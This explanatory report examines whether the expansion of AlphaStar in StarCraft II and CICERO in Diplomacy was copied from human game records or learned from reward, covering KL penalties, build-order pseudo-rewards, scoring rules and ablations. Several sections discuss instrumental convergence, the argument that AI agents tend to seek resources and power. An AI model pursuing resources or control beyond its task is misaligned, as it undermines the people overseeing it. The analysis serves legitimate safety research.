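# Copied or learned from reward: human game records and the expansion of AlphaStar and CICERO

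## The two games, the two agents and the problem with their training data

AlphaStar and CICERO are artificial intelligence systems that play strategy games against people. The London laboratory DeepMind built AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, a science-fiction war game, and presented it in 2019. Meta, which owns Facebook, built CICERO to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest, and presented it in 2022. Both learned partly by copying human play from large archives of recorded games, and partly by playing and receiving a reward for good results.

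Both agents also expand. In StarCraft II, AlphaStar builds more bases to gather more resources, and in Diplomacy, CICERO captures more of the map. This interests AI risk researchers because a well-known argument predicts that capable agents will gather resources and control almost regardless of their goals. This report calls the behaviour acquisitiveness, meaning a tendency to gain and hold resources, territory or control, with no claim about motives. If a reward for winning were enough to make a program acquisitive, that would be some support for the argument. But people expand in these games too, and a system trained on human games could have learned to expand from them.

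### How the games reward expansion

Competitive StarCraft II is usually played by two opponents on a map with scattered deposits of minerals and a gas called vespene. Each player begins with a small base and a few worker units, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the paper by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues that presented AlphaStar. The workers gather resources, which players spend on soldiers, buildings and better technology. A player who loses every building loses the game.

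The income from one base is limited. Only one worker can mine a cluster of minerals at a time, so workers start to queue. Nebu's *Game Guide*, published by the game's maker, Blizzard, puts the ideal number at 16 to 24 workers on minerals and six on gas. Workers beyond that add no income. The deposits also run out. A standard base held 10,800 minerals before Blizzard's *StarCraft II 5.0.16 PTR Patch Notes* announced a small increase for a test version of the game. A player who wants a growing income therefore has to build a second base beside fresh deposits, and later a third. More income buys a bigger army to destroy the opponent's buildings.

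Building a new base is still risky. In Blizzard's advice column *Midgame Moves*, the StarCraft commentator Ravi Pareek estimates that a base takes a minute and a half to two minutes to earn back its cost, and the player is vulnerable for that long. Jared Krensel, another well-known figure in the game, advises going no more than eight workers ahead of an equal opponent, or perhaps 16, since workers cost money that could have bought soldiers. According to the column, a player who stays stingy runs short of options and has to take the risk sooner or later. But an all-out early attack from a single base is a viable alternative, so an agent that expands well has learned something about when expanding is worthwhile.

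Diplomacy has much less of an economy. Seven players, each controlling a European power at the start of the twentieth century, move armies and fleets around a map of 75 provinces, 34 of which contain a supply centre. According to *SPIN-Bench* (2025), a test of language models that includes the game, every power starts with three centres except Russia, which starts with four. That leaves 12 unowned.

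Each centre supports one unit. At the end of each year, a power with more centres than units may build more units, and a power with more units than centres must disband the surplus. Taking a centre from a rival can therefore let the winner add a unit and may force the loser to remove one. A power with no centres is out of the game, and one that reaches 18, a majority, wins outright.

Few players reach the 18 supply centers needed to win. Equal forces usually block each other, so a player who wants to advance needs support from another player's units, as Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the paper that presented CICERO. Players bargain in private before each turn, but their promises aren't binding. Experienced players also tend to combine against anyone close to 18, according to *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium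 Search* (2020), which presented an earlier agent for the version without messages. Most games therefore end by agreement or at a fixed date, and a scoring rule determines what each position is worth.

### How the agents learned, and how well they played

A game-playing agent chooses its actions using a policy, a function that gives the probability of each possible action in a given situation. One training method adjusts the policy to imitate human game records, and the other adjusts it to earn more reward.

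Imitation learning, also called behavioural cloning or supervised learning, trains a policy on records of human games to predict what the player did next, whether or not the move was good. *CICERO* (2022), Meta's announcement of the system, gives an example of how this can go wrong. Suppose a rival writes to the agent, "I'm glad we agreed that you will move your unit out of Paris!" In the records, such messages appear only after a real agreement. An agent that purely copies might leave Paris, though it agreed to nothing and the move is a blunder, because it has learned what people do after such a message but not why.

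Self-play reinforcement learning can train an agent without human examples. The agent plays against copies or past versions of itself and receives a numerical reward based on the result. Training then raises the probability of actions that led to better results than expected. This method has produced strong chess and Go programs that did not learn their habits from people.

DeepMind and Meta each combined imitation of human games with learning from reward. DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate players in 971,000 recorded games of StarCraft II. Meta had 125,261 human games of Diplomacy and penalised CICERO in self-play for straying too far from human behaviour. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three playable races, and Vinyals and colleagues put it above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. CICERO played 40 anonymous games in an online league, scored more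 than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

### A reward for winning and a score for territory

For each game of StarCraft II, AlphaStar received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Rewards were not discounted, so a late win counted as much as an early one. AlphaStar received no reward for minerals, workers or bases. The only other rewards in its training were for following strategies from human games.

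DeepMind had already tried rewarding agents for resources. In *StarCraft II*, the paper that opened the game to AI researchers, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) trained small agents without human data under two rewards. One was the result of the game, and the other was the "Blizzard score", which adds up a player's unspent resources, research, units and buildings. A new base doesn't raise this score at first, because the player has only turned minerals into a building of the same value. The gain comes later, through extra mining. Most of the agents trained on this score learned only to leave their first workers undisturbed and built nothing more. The agents trained on the result of the game did no better, and none found a workable strategy.

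A simpler exercise in the same paper started agents with a small base and rewarded them for the total resources they collected in a limited time. To do well, an agent had to build more workers and expand. Only the best agent learned even to add workers, and it averaged 3,978 points, against 6,880 for a novice human and 7,566 for a Grandmaster. The result shows that an agent can have a direct reason to expand and still not discover how, which is much of why DeepMind turned to human records. It does not show that reward cannot produce expansion, because these were baseline agents with little training by later standards.

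Diplomacy's scoring is much closer to a payment for territory. In the games that CICERO played, a power that reached 18 centres took the whole score. If nobody had done so by the end of the game year 1908, the sum-of-squares rule divided it. Write Cᵢ for the number of centres that player i holds. The player's share is

Cᵢ² / (C₁² + C₂² + … + C₇²).

Suppose a game stops with five powers left, holding 10, 8, 6, 5 and 5 centres. The squares are 100, 64, 36, 25 and 25, which add up to 250, so the leader's share is 100/250, or 40%. The last column of the table shows what happens if the leader takes one more centre from Player D before the game stops.

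| Player | Centres | Square | Share of the score | Share after A takes one centre from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 40.0% | 46.2% |
| B | 8 | 64 | 25.6% | 24.4% |
| C | 6 | 36 | 14.4% | 13.7% |
| D | 5 | 25 | 10.0% | 6.1% |
| E | 5 | 25 | 10.0% | 9.5% |
| Two eliminated players | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

One capture raises A's score by about six percentage points and slightly lowers the scores of B, C and E, although they have lost no territory. A would gain just as much on the final turn, with no time left to use the extra unit. Seven equally good players would average one seventh each, about 14.3%, which *DipLLM* (2025), a paper on a later Diplomacy agent, uses as the benchmark for this rule. CICERO averaged 25.8% and its opponents 12.4%.

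Other ways of scoring a draw give less weight to territory. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), which proposes a more cooperative variant of the game, lists sum-of-squares and draw-size scoring as two rules in use on webDiplomacy, where CICERO played and its human games came from. Draw-size scoring divides the points equally among all survivors, so each of the five in the example above would receive 20%, and A's extra centre would add nothing. Territory then matters as protection against elimination and as a route to 18 centres.

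### What expansion could be evidence for

This is interesting outside the games because of an argument called instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals will find the same intermediate goals useful, such as gaining resources, and will therefore tend to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's formulation and separates two claims in it. The first is that certain things raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. The second is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Thorstad does not think the second claim follows from the first, because agents have several goals at once. For example, money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad still would not rob a bank.

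*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses decision theory and reaches a more favourable but still guarded verdict. It concludes that there is at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals. But the claim may have little predictive value, because we often cannot tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. It is more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

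A game looks like an easy place to test whether an agent will pursue something because it is useful. Bases are clearly useful in StarCraft II, and one can check whether an agent rewarded only for winning comes to build them. In *instrumental convergence bounty*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, a user offered $100 for a convincing example of instrumental convergence. A commenter suggested looking at any agent that had learned a game with resources, and named AlphaStar as one that "should definitely work".

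The same thread contains a reason to leave CICERO out of such a test. When another user brought up Civilization IV, a computer game about building empires, the reply was that conquering the world there is "just the actual goal". Much the same is true of Diplomacy under sum-of-squares scoring, which rewards players for holding centres, so we don't need a theory of useful intermediate goals to explain why an agent collects them. StarCraft II is the better test because its reward doesn't count resources, but it is still limited, since AlphaStar only ever had the goal of winning and instrumental convergence is a claim about many goals.

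AlphaStar's human records make even this test inconclusive, because AlphaStar could have copied expansion from them. Similarly, an apprentice baker might spend years copying a master who opens a new shop whenever the old one gets crowded, then run a bakery and open a second shop. The apprentice might have thought of this alone, since second shops do make money. But the second shop is no evidence of that, because an apprentice who merely copied the master would have opened it too. Statisticians call copying a confound here, meaning a second possible cause that would produce the same observation, so the observation can't show which cause was at work.

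Good human players expand because expansion helps them win under the rules of both games, so copying and reward push an agent in the same direction. (Some would add that evolution gave people an appetite for power, which a copy might inherit.) If people had habitually refused to expand, an AlphaStar that expanded would have suggested learning from reward. Because they do expand, even the most suggestive observations are ambiguous. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the January announcement of an early version, reports that risky early attacks were popular among the agents when they first began playing one another. The agents later dropped these attacks, and one of the strategies that followed strengthened their economy by putting more workers on a base than usual. They seem to have learned the value of an economy from reward. Yet these agents had begun by imitating the economic habits of human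 players, and this strategy added workers rather than bases.

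## Three explanations of the expansion and what each predicts

There are three main explanations of why AlphaStar and CICERO expand. The agents may have learned to expand by copying people. They may have learned it from reward, and might have done so without any human records. In Diplomacy, expansion may need little explanation, because the rules count territory as the score. All three explanations can be true of the same agent, but they lead to different predictions about agents trained in other ways.

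### Expansion copied from people

AlphaStar learned to predict human actions before it played for a reward. According to DeepMind, this stage taught it "the basic micro and macro-strategies used by players on the StarCraft ladder", the game's online ranking. Micro means controlling individual units, and macro means managing the economy, which includes deciding when to build a new base. Vinyals and colleagues tested an agent that had only imitated people, and it ranked above 84% of human players. It would be hard to reach that rank on a single base in every game, so AlphaStar had probably learned to expand before reward training began.

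The human influence continued during reward training. Each agent started as a copy of the imitator, and DeepMind added a penalty that grew as the agent's action probabilities moved away from the imitator's. This is called a KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Meta used the same kind of penalty to keep CICERO close to human play. Such a penalty favors expanding when people would, whether or not expansion helps the agent win.

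At least one human trait seems to have lasted through reward training. AlphaStar could select any set of units anywhere on the map, more flexibly than people can, but Vinyals and colleagues write that it does not seem to exploit this ability "because of the human prior", meaning the tendencies it learned from imitation. If reward training left a human limitation in place, it could have left human expansion in place too. The evidence that the limitation lasted is thin, though, since it comes from the impressions of Dario Wünsch, a professional player who co-authored the paper.

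Copying explains the agents' economy less well where it departed from good human practice. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a news report on the early version's matches against two professionals, lists overcrowded mineral deposits among the choices that professionals would question. But the early agents had copied ordinary ranked players, who may overcrowd their bases by mistake.

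### Expansion learned because it wins

If reward explains the expansion, the human games only guided which strategies the agents tried. Extra bases help a player win, so an agent that tries them and uses them well will win more often, and training will make it build them more often.

DeepMind's reasons for using human data fit this account. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it starts to build aircraft, it will play worse at first because it cannot use them yet. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps that would make aircraft worthwhile. Human records get an agent past this obstacle. DeepMind also used them "to encourage robust behaviour against likely human play".

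A new base poses the same problem, although the paper does not use it as an example. AlphaStar made a decision about every 370 milliseconds, so it would make roughly 240 to 320 decisions in the time that Ravi Pareek estimates a base needs to earn back its cost. An agent that builds the base but never sends workers to it, or leaves it undefended, will tend to lose, and training will then make it less likely to build new bases. A beginner's failure to expand is therefore poor evidence that expansion isn't worthwhile.

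A theoretical argument also supports the reward explanation in StarCraft, where two players compete and one's win is the other's loss. Bakhtin and colleagues note in the CICERO paper that in finite games of this kind, certain self-play methods will reach a policy that does not lose on average if the game is balanced. If playing that well requires extra bases, self-play would eventually learn to build them without human help. But the result assumes enough computing power and a large enough network, and StarCraft may require far more than anyone can afford.

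No such guarantee exists for Diplomacy, where seven players need one another's support. Human records did help earlier Diplomacy agents search the legal actions. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that a player often has more than 10²⁰ of these in a turn. The paper presented an agent that plays the version without messages and learned from no human games.

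Meta's main reason for anchoring CICERO to human play was different. In games that involve cooperation, Bakhtin and colleagues write in the CICERO paper, an agent that has practised only against itself may learn to play in a way that is "incompatible with human norms and expectations". More computing power would not fix this. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give the example of an agent that learns to communicate only through self-play, which would almost certainly not learn English. They contrast this purpose with that of earlier KL penalties, including AlphaStar's, which typically served to "improve sample efficiency and aid exploration", meaning that they helped agents learn from fewer games and find good strategies.

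Neither team said that an agent has to learn from people that territory is worth having. This supports the reward explanation only weakly, because the developers were justifying a training method, not explaining expansion. An agent that copies people to find good strategies, or to be a better ally, also copies how eagerly they expand, even if nobody chose the human records for that purpose.

### Expansion as the assigned task

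The simplest explanation for CICERO's expansion is that Meta trained it to gain territory. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes each player's goal as "to gain control of as many SCs [supply centres] as possible". CICERO compared possible moves using a prediction of each player's final score. Under the sum-of-squares rule, that score depends on how many centres each player holds. An agent that maximises it will take centres, so on this explanation CICERO's expansion is not evidence that machines have a general tendency to accumulate things.

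Under this explanation, CICERO's expansion is not evidence that it imitated humans or learned to take territory as a means to something else. But a centre in Diplomacy both adds to the score and supports a unit that can help capture the next centre, so someone watching CICERO take a centre mid-game can't tell how much each benefit contributed to the move.

Draw-size scoring, which gives all survivors equal shares, separates the explanations better. Territory then helps a player only to survive or to have a chance of winning outright, much as a base does in StarCraft.

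This explanation accounts for little of AlphaStar's expansion, because its reward for winning did not count bases. Buildings have some value of their own in StarCraft, since a player who loses all of them loses the game, so a base in a far corner can delay defeat. But a cheaper building there would do the same, so this can't be the main reason to build a mining base.

### What started it, what kept it, and whether it needed people

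These explanations conflict less than they seem to, because they partly answer different questions: what started the behaviour, what kept it going during reward training, and whether it would have appeared without human data. An agent may have copied expansion from human games and kept doing it because it was rewarded, and might still have learned it without those games.

AlphaStar and CICERO both began by imitating people who expanded, so copying almost certainly started their expansion. This does not show that they needed human examples to learn it.

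What kept it going is harder to say, because reward and the KL penalty were both at work. Without a penalty, human habits can fade. Bakhtin and colleagues found in 2022 that a Diplomacy agent that began as an imitator drifted away from human play during self-play. With a penalty, the outcome depends on how strong it is. In the planning method behind CICERO, each player is assumed to seek the highest value of

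expected score − λ × (KL divergence from human play).

Human play here means a fixed imitation of it, the anchor policy. The number λ (lambda) sets the price of departing from that policy. The probability of an action a then becomes proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ),

where τ(a) is the probability of the action under the anchor policy and Q(a) is its expected score.

Suppose a player can either capture a centre or hold, and capturing adds 0.03 (three percentage points) to the expected score. The table shows how often the player captures if people in that position would do so 10% of the time, and if they would do so 90% of the time.

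| λ | People capture 10% of the time | People capture 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 11% | 91% |
| 0.03 | 23% | 96% |
| 0.003 | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |

When people hold back, lowering λ changes the player's behaviour completely, so we can see the score taking over from imitation. The player captures at every λ when people already capture, so we learn very little from its behaviour about whether the score or the penalty is responsible. The second case is probably more common for AlphaStar and CICERO, since good human players expand in both games.

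AlphaStar and CICERO, as DeepMind and Meta presented them, both learned from human data, so whether expansion would have appeared without it is a question about a different agent. The answer also depends on how long that agent trains. Expansion might not appear in a run as long as AlphaStar's but still appear in one a thousand times longer. In Diplomacy the starting point may matter too, since the 2021 paper by Bakhtin and colleagues suggests that self-play can settle into quite different styles of play depending on where it begins. An agent trained without human data might pursue centres as strongly as CICERO does but use different methods to get them.

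These answers are easy to confuse. AlphaStar may have copied expansion from people and still have been able to learn it without them. If reward kept AlphaStar expanding, it may still have been unable to produce the habit from nothing, because training can only strengthen actions that an agent tries.

### Four observations that could help

An agent trained only to imitate people shows how much expansion copying can produce without reward. Even if this agent expands, reward training might still change when the full system expands, or make it expand in situations that the human records rarely cover.

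An agent trained without human data gives more direct evidence. If it expands, human records are not necessary for expansion. If it doesn't, the result is less informative, because either expansion has little value or the search didn't go far enough to show its value. The agents that DeepMind trained without human data in 2017 played too poorly for us to tell which.

In Diplomacy, expansion is also hard to measure. The board has 34 centres, so once players own all of them, seven copies of one agent hold an average of 34/7, or about 4.9 each, whether they fight over every border or leave each other alone. A useful test would have to measure something else, such as how often the agents attack or how many centres one agent gains against fixed opponents.

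Weakening the KL penalty leaves an agent freer to pursue a higher score. To identify the cause of its expansion, we need to know both whether it then expands more or less and whether its results improve. The direction alone is not enough because the most successful amount of expansion could be more or less than people choose. If the agent expands less and wins more, the human records had probably been making it expand too much.

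The clearest test would be a game in which expansion is not rewarded, since copying would then favor expansion and reward would not. The agent would have to train under the new rules, because a habit learned from reward, like a copied one, can persist after the reward is gone. The human records would also have to come from games that did reward expansion. According to Brown and colleagues, CICERO's anchor policy received the scoring system as an input, so it could have learned how people adapt to different scoring rules. Even a pure imitator might therefore stop expanding when the score no longer rewarded it.

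The table gives the prediction that follows if each explanation is the main one. The last column applies to Diplomacy under sum-of-squares scoring.

| Observation | Copying | Reward | Territory is the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that only imitates people | Expands about as much as the people it copied | Also expands, because people had already learned that it helps; reward training then improves on their choices | Takes centres, because the people it copied were playing for the score |
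| A human-free agent | Expands little or not at all | Expands, if training lasts long enough for it to learn how | Takes centres, perhaps with tactics unlike those of people |
| An agent with a weaker KL penalty | Drifts away from human levels of expansion, with no gain in results | Moves towards the amount that wins most, which may be more or less than people choose | Puts more weight on centres and less on human habits |
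| A game in which expansion does not pay | Keeps expanding, unless the records show people adapting to such a game | Stops after enough training under the new rules | Stops after enough training under a score that ignores territory |

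## How human replays shaped AlphaStar's training

DeepMind used human games at five points in AlphaStar's training, and each could have taught AlphaStar to expand or discouraged it from giving up expansion. It trained a policy to imitate replays, which are recordings of games, and started every later agent as a copy of that policy. It penalised those agents for acting differently from the imitation policy and rewarded some of them for following the strategy of a particular human game. It also repeatedly reset some agents to the imitation policy during training.

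### Imitating 971,000 replays

Blizzard gives each player a Match Making Rating (MMR), much like a chess rating. Vinyals and colleagues took 971,000 replays from players rated above 3,500, the top 22%, and trained one policy for each of the game's three races, Terran, Protoss and Zerg. An action in StarCraft has several parts, including what to do, which units should do it and where. At each step of a replay, the policy gave a probability to every option for each part, and training raised the probability of what the person had done.

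Training reduced an error measured as the KL divergence between the human action and the policy's probabilities. When the human action is known, this equals the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gave to that action. If a player starts a new base and the policy gave that choice a probability of 10%, the error is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. If it gave 90%, the error is about 0.1. Reducing the error over all the replays teaches the policy to build bases about as often as these players did, and in similar situations. Whether a particular base helped its owner win does not affect the error at this stage.

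DeepMind then fine-tuned the policy only on replays of games won by players rated above 6,200, which is higher than the finished AlphaStar's own rating with Terran or Zerg. The fine-tuning used 16,000 of these replays and raised the policy's win rate against one of the game's built-in computer opponents from 87% to 96% in Protoss-versus-Protoss games.

Imitating only winning games can teach a policy some of what a reward for winning would have taught it. If well-timed bases helped these players win, their wins will contain more well-timed bases than their losses. Some of the imitator's expansion may therefore reflect what works in the game, although the imitator never received a reward. The effect may be small, since the policy trained on these 16,000 games only after training on a far larger set that included losses. The fine-tuned policies also did not reach the level of the experts they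 copied. They had ratings of 3,947 for Terran, 3,607 for Protoss and 3,544 for Zerg, not far above the minimum for the players in the larger set.

### Every agent started as the imitator

DeepMind then trained 12 agents in a league, a growing pool of opponents that included frozen copies of earlier agents. Three were main agents, one for each race, which later played against people online. Three main exploiters trained only to beat the main agents and so expose their weaknesses. Six league exploiters looked for weaknesses in the whole pool. All 12 began with the parameters of the imitation policy for their race, and in 44 days the league produced almost 900 frozen players.

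All of these agents could build a second base from the first day, so none had to discover it. *AI and Wargaming* (2020), a survey of game-playing AI and its military uses, warns that human demonstrations can bias reinforcement learning towards human-like play. Starting from human play can cause this bias without any further pressure to play like humans, since training mostly adjusts what an agent already does.

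The starting point also affected the opponents. Every player in the league descended from a policy that imitated people, so an agent learned what wins against broadly human styles of play. If its opponents expand at the usual human times, an agent that stays on one base has to win early or fall behind in income. An agent that learned without human games would meet different opponents, at least at first, and might find that a different number of bases works best. Human games therefore indirectly shaped even the part of AlphaStar's expansion that it learned from the reward for winning.

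### The penalty for leaving human play

Throughout reinforcement learning, DeepMind kept the KL penalty that pulled each agent towards the imitation policy. Write h(a) for the imitator's probability of taking action a, and π(a) for the agent's. With the imitator as the reference, the usual form of the penalty is

KL = Σ h(a) × ln( h(a) / π(a) ),

where the sum runs over all the possible actions.

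Suppose the imitator would build a base 90% of the time in a certain position. An agent that also builds it 90% of the time gets no penalty. If the agent builds it 50% of the time, the penalty is 0.37. At 10% it is 1.76, and at 1% it is 3.82. The penalty has no upper limit, so it is very large for an agent that completely stops doing something people nearly always do, but small for one that does it somewhat less often. The penalty also applies to an agent that expands more than people do. If the imitator would build a base 10% of the time and the agent builds it 90% of the time, the penalty is again 1.76.

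How long the penalty lasts in each game also matters, because players usually decide on their second base early. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes a smaller agent that the Chinese company Tencent modelled on AlphaStar, which received the penalty only in the first four minutes of each match. That would still cover many second bases, but afterwards the agent would be free to choose its own economy. Vinyals and colleagues describe AlphaStar's penalty as continual.

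### Strategies taken from particular games

Staying near the human average does not make an agent practise many different strategies, so DeepMind sampled individual human games and summarised each one as a strategy statistic, z. One part of z is the build order, the first 20 buildings and units the player constructed, in sequence. The other part lists the units, buildings, upgrades and special effects present during the game.

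DeepMind supplied z as an extra input during both imitation and reinforcement learning. During imitation, it set z to zero 10% of the time so that the policy also learned to play without a set strategy. During reinforcement learning, the main agents could receive a pseudo-reward for matching each part of z. The pseudo-reward for the build order depended on the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into another. The pseudo-reward for the contents of the game depended on the Hamming distance, the number of places where two lists of equal length differ. A smaller distance gave a higher pseudo-reward.

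Each type of pseudo-reward had a 25% chance of being active. If there were two types and DeepMind drew them independently, both were inactive about 56% of the time.

Pseudo-rewards make it easier to learn plans whose benefits come late, because they can encourage the early steps even in a game the agent loses. An agent with a suitable z can receive credit for building a second base without waiting for the income to produce a win.

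### What skipping a base costs

A real opening shows how strongly the build order could favour expansion. *TacticCraft* (2025), a paper on directing StarCraft agents with instructions in plain language, prints a typical one for a Zerg player. The Zerg base is called a Hatchery, and the player starts a second one 48 seconds into the game. Written out in full, the order has 11 items:

Overlord, **Hatchery**, Spawning Pool, Extractor, Overlord, Queen, Queen, Overlord, Roach Warren, Overlord, Overlord.

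DI-engine, an open-source library of reinforcement learning code, has a standard way to compute edit distance. Write D(i, j) for the distance between the first i items of the agent's list and the first j items of the human list. If item i in the agent's list is the same as item j in the human list, then

D(i, j) = D(i−1, j−1).

If they differ, the program adds one edit to the cheapest of the three ways to continue:

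D(i, j) = 1 + min{ D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1) }.

The table gives the result for several things that an agent might do when its z contains the opening above.

| What the agent builds | Edits that restore the human order | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The same 11 items in the same order | None | 0 |
| Everything except the Hatchery | Insert a Hatchery | 1 |
| An extra Overlord in place of the Hatchery | Substitute a Hatchery | 1 |
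| Everything except the Hatchery, then a Roach at the end | Insert a Hatchery, delete the Roach | 2 |
| The Hatchery just after the Spawning Pool, not before it | Delete the Hatchery, insert it earlier | 2 |
| The Hatchery last of all | Delete the Hatchery, insert it earlier | 2 |
| The human order, then a further Hatchery | Delete the last Hatchery | 1 |

An agent with this z loses pseudo-reward if it skips the second base, so it has a reason to expand besides winning. AlphaStar's build orders have 20 places, so an agent that leaves out a base will usually add another item at the end, making the distance 2. DeepMind's calculation may differ in detail. For example, DI-engine has an option to add a penalty when two matching items differ in some other detail, which could be a building's location.

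The edit distance rewards similarity to one human game, not expansion itself. It penalizes building the Hatchery late as much as replacing it with a Roach at the end of the list, and it also penalizes an extra Hatchery. If DeepMind had drawn z from a player who attacked early from a single base, the same rule would have penalized the agent for expanding. How much z encouraged expansion overall depended on how often the sampled players expanded early.

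The part of z that records the contents of a game probably has little effect on expansion. In Tencent's agent, this part indicates which units appeared in the replay, and AlphaStar's use of Hamming distance suggests a similar yes-or-no list. Every player starts with a base, so the entry for a Hatchery would be "yes" whether a Zerg player ended up with one or five. A longer list of advanced units might indirectly push an agent towards a bigger economy, because advanced units take more resources to build.

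The build order also covers only the early game. Vinyals and colleagues define it as the "first 20 constructed buildings and units". This includes bases and, taken literally, workers, although the *TacticCraft* example leaves workers out. If workers count, they take up many of the 20 places, since players start with a dozen and keep adding more. The second base in the example would still fit, because a Zerg player can produce only a handful of units in the first 48 seconds, but a third base might not. Either way, the agent earns no build-order pseudo-reward for a base built after the twentieth item, so z supports early expansion much more than building a large economy later.

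### Exploiters that went back to human play

During training, DeepMind reset exploiters to the parameters of the imitation policy but never reset the main agents. When a main exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of its games, or reached four billion steps, DeepMind added a frozen copy of it to the league and reset the original. A league exploiter joined the league once it beat every player there more than 70% of the time, or after two billion steps, and then had a 25% chance of being reset.

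Han and colleagues estimate from the published numbers that the step limits alone reset each main exploiter about once a day and each league exploiter about once every two days. At that rate, each main exploiter would have restarted from a network trained on human games more than 40 times over 44 days.

The resets affected the main agents through their opponents. A newly reset exploiter opens the game as a human player might, then trains to beat the main agents. If a main agent expanded too greedily, an exploiter could learn to punish it with an early attack, and the main agent would have to expand more carefully or defend better. The resets thus kept the main agents facing human strategies without making them copy those strategies.

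The resets also suggest that the imitation policy already contained a lot of skill. Han and colleagues note that the league exploiters kept getting stronger despite being reset, which implies that an agent could go from the imitation policy to a level close to the main agents within a single training period. AlphaStar trained so fast that its agents got a great deal of practice in a day or two, but such quick progress would still be surprising if they had to relearn the basics of the economy each time.

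### The training loss

Training adjusts an agent to minimise a quantity called the loss. Vinyals and colleagues describe AlphaStar's loss as a weighted sum. For a main agent, it has roughly this form:

L = L_win + a × L_order + b × L_contents + c × KL + d × L_entropy

The letters a to d are weights. When DeepMind switched off a pseudo-reward, its term had no effect.

| Term | What lowers it | Refers to |
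|---|---|---|
| L_win | Taking actions that lead to wins more often | Winning |
| L_order | Building things in the same order as the sampled player | Human play |
| L_contents | Having the same units, buildings and upgrades as the sampled player | Human play |
| KL | Choosing actions with probabilities close to the imitator's | Human play |
| L_entropy | Keeping some randomness in the choice of actions | Neither |

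Only one term refers to winning, but each term's influence depends on its weight and on how much it changes when the agent changes its play. Suppose that building a second base would lower the agent's chance of winning by five percentage points in some position. A win is worth +1 and a loss −1, so the base lowers the expected win-loss reward by 0.1. The agent will still learn to build it if, roughly, the weighted human terms favour the base by more than 0.1.

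L_win includes a method that makes it easier to learn the value of a base. To judge an action, the agent compares what followed with a prediction of how the game would go, made by a part of the system called the value function. Comparing the prediction only with the final result can mislead, because an agent might build a base, pull ahead and then lose the game through a reckless attack, and the loss would count against the base as well as the attack.

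DeepMind's upgoing policy update (UPGO) keeps later mistakes from counting against an earlier good decision. It follows the game only while the agent's later actions are at least as good as expected. At the first worse-than-expected action, it stops and uses the value function's prediction for that point. If an agent builds a base and later makes a bad attack, the base still gets credit for the strong position before the attack. This helps reward reinforce expansion without human examples, provided that the agent builds bases often enough to learn from them.

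### Limits on the human influence

DeepMind also trained the main agents without z for part of the time. In those games, an agent could choose its own strategy instead of following a human build order, though the KL penalty still applied and its training had started from human games. The version that reached Grandmaster on the public ranking played without z in every game, so its expansion there was not a response to a build order it received for the match. But the same network had played both with and without z, so habits that pseudo-rewards strengthened in some games could carry over to the others.

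The reward for winning could also outweigh the KL penalty. Vinyals and colleagues report that the mix of units changed during league training, so the agents did not simply keep to what they had learned by imitation. Their chart of these changes, which shows the units that Protoss agents built, gives little information about the economy because it leaves out workers "for clarity" and has no entry for bases.

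Tencent's agent is another sign that human guidance can fade. Han and colleagues found that changing z had less and less effect on their main agent's play as reinforcement learning continued, even though they had copied AlphaStar's pseudo-rewards, including the 25% probability. They had to keep the league varied in other ways, such as by adding exploiters that began from imitations of particular human strategies. Their agent played only Zerg and trained on far less computing power than AlphaStar, so z may have kept its influence longer in DeepMind's league.

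## What tests of AlphaStar and other StarCraft agents show

To test how much AlphaStar depended on human games, DeepMind ran an ablation, which means retraining a system without one component to see what that component contributed. One of the retrained agents had no human data, but it played too badly to show whether a reward for winning teaches AlphaStar to expand.

### AlphaStar without human games

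DeepMind ran the ablation in a simpler setting than the full league. The agents played only Protoss against Protoss, on one map. There were no exploiters, so each agent practised half the time against its current self and half against past versions. Training stopped after 10 billion steps, which took a little over two days at DeepMind's speed of about 50,000 steps a second for each agent, compared with 44 days for the full league.

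Vinyals and colleagues rated the agents on the Elo scale, best known from chess, where a larger gap between two ratings means the stronger player wins more often. The test opponents included 40 early players from the full league and agents that followed 17 hand-picked strategies, such as building aircraft early. A bot that never acts has a rating of zero.

| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Bot that never acts | 0 |
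| AlphaStar with no human data | 149 |
| Built-in bot, "Very Easy" | 418 |
| Built-in bot, "Elite" | 603 |
| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the KL penalty and the strategy statistic z | 1,540 |

The human-free agent came out well below the weakest opponent that ships with the game. DeepMind's formula for its league ratings gives a sense of how weak that is. It puts the chance that player A beats player B at about

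Φ((r_A − r_B) / 400),

where r is a player's rating and Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If the same formula applies here, the human-free agent would beat the bot that never acts about 64% of the time, and the Very Easy bot about 25% of the time. These figures are rough. The formula gives the imitator an 80% chance against the Elite bot, but DeepMind's imitation policy won 87% of such games even before fine-tuning.

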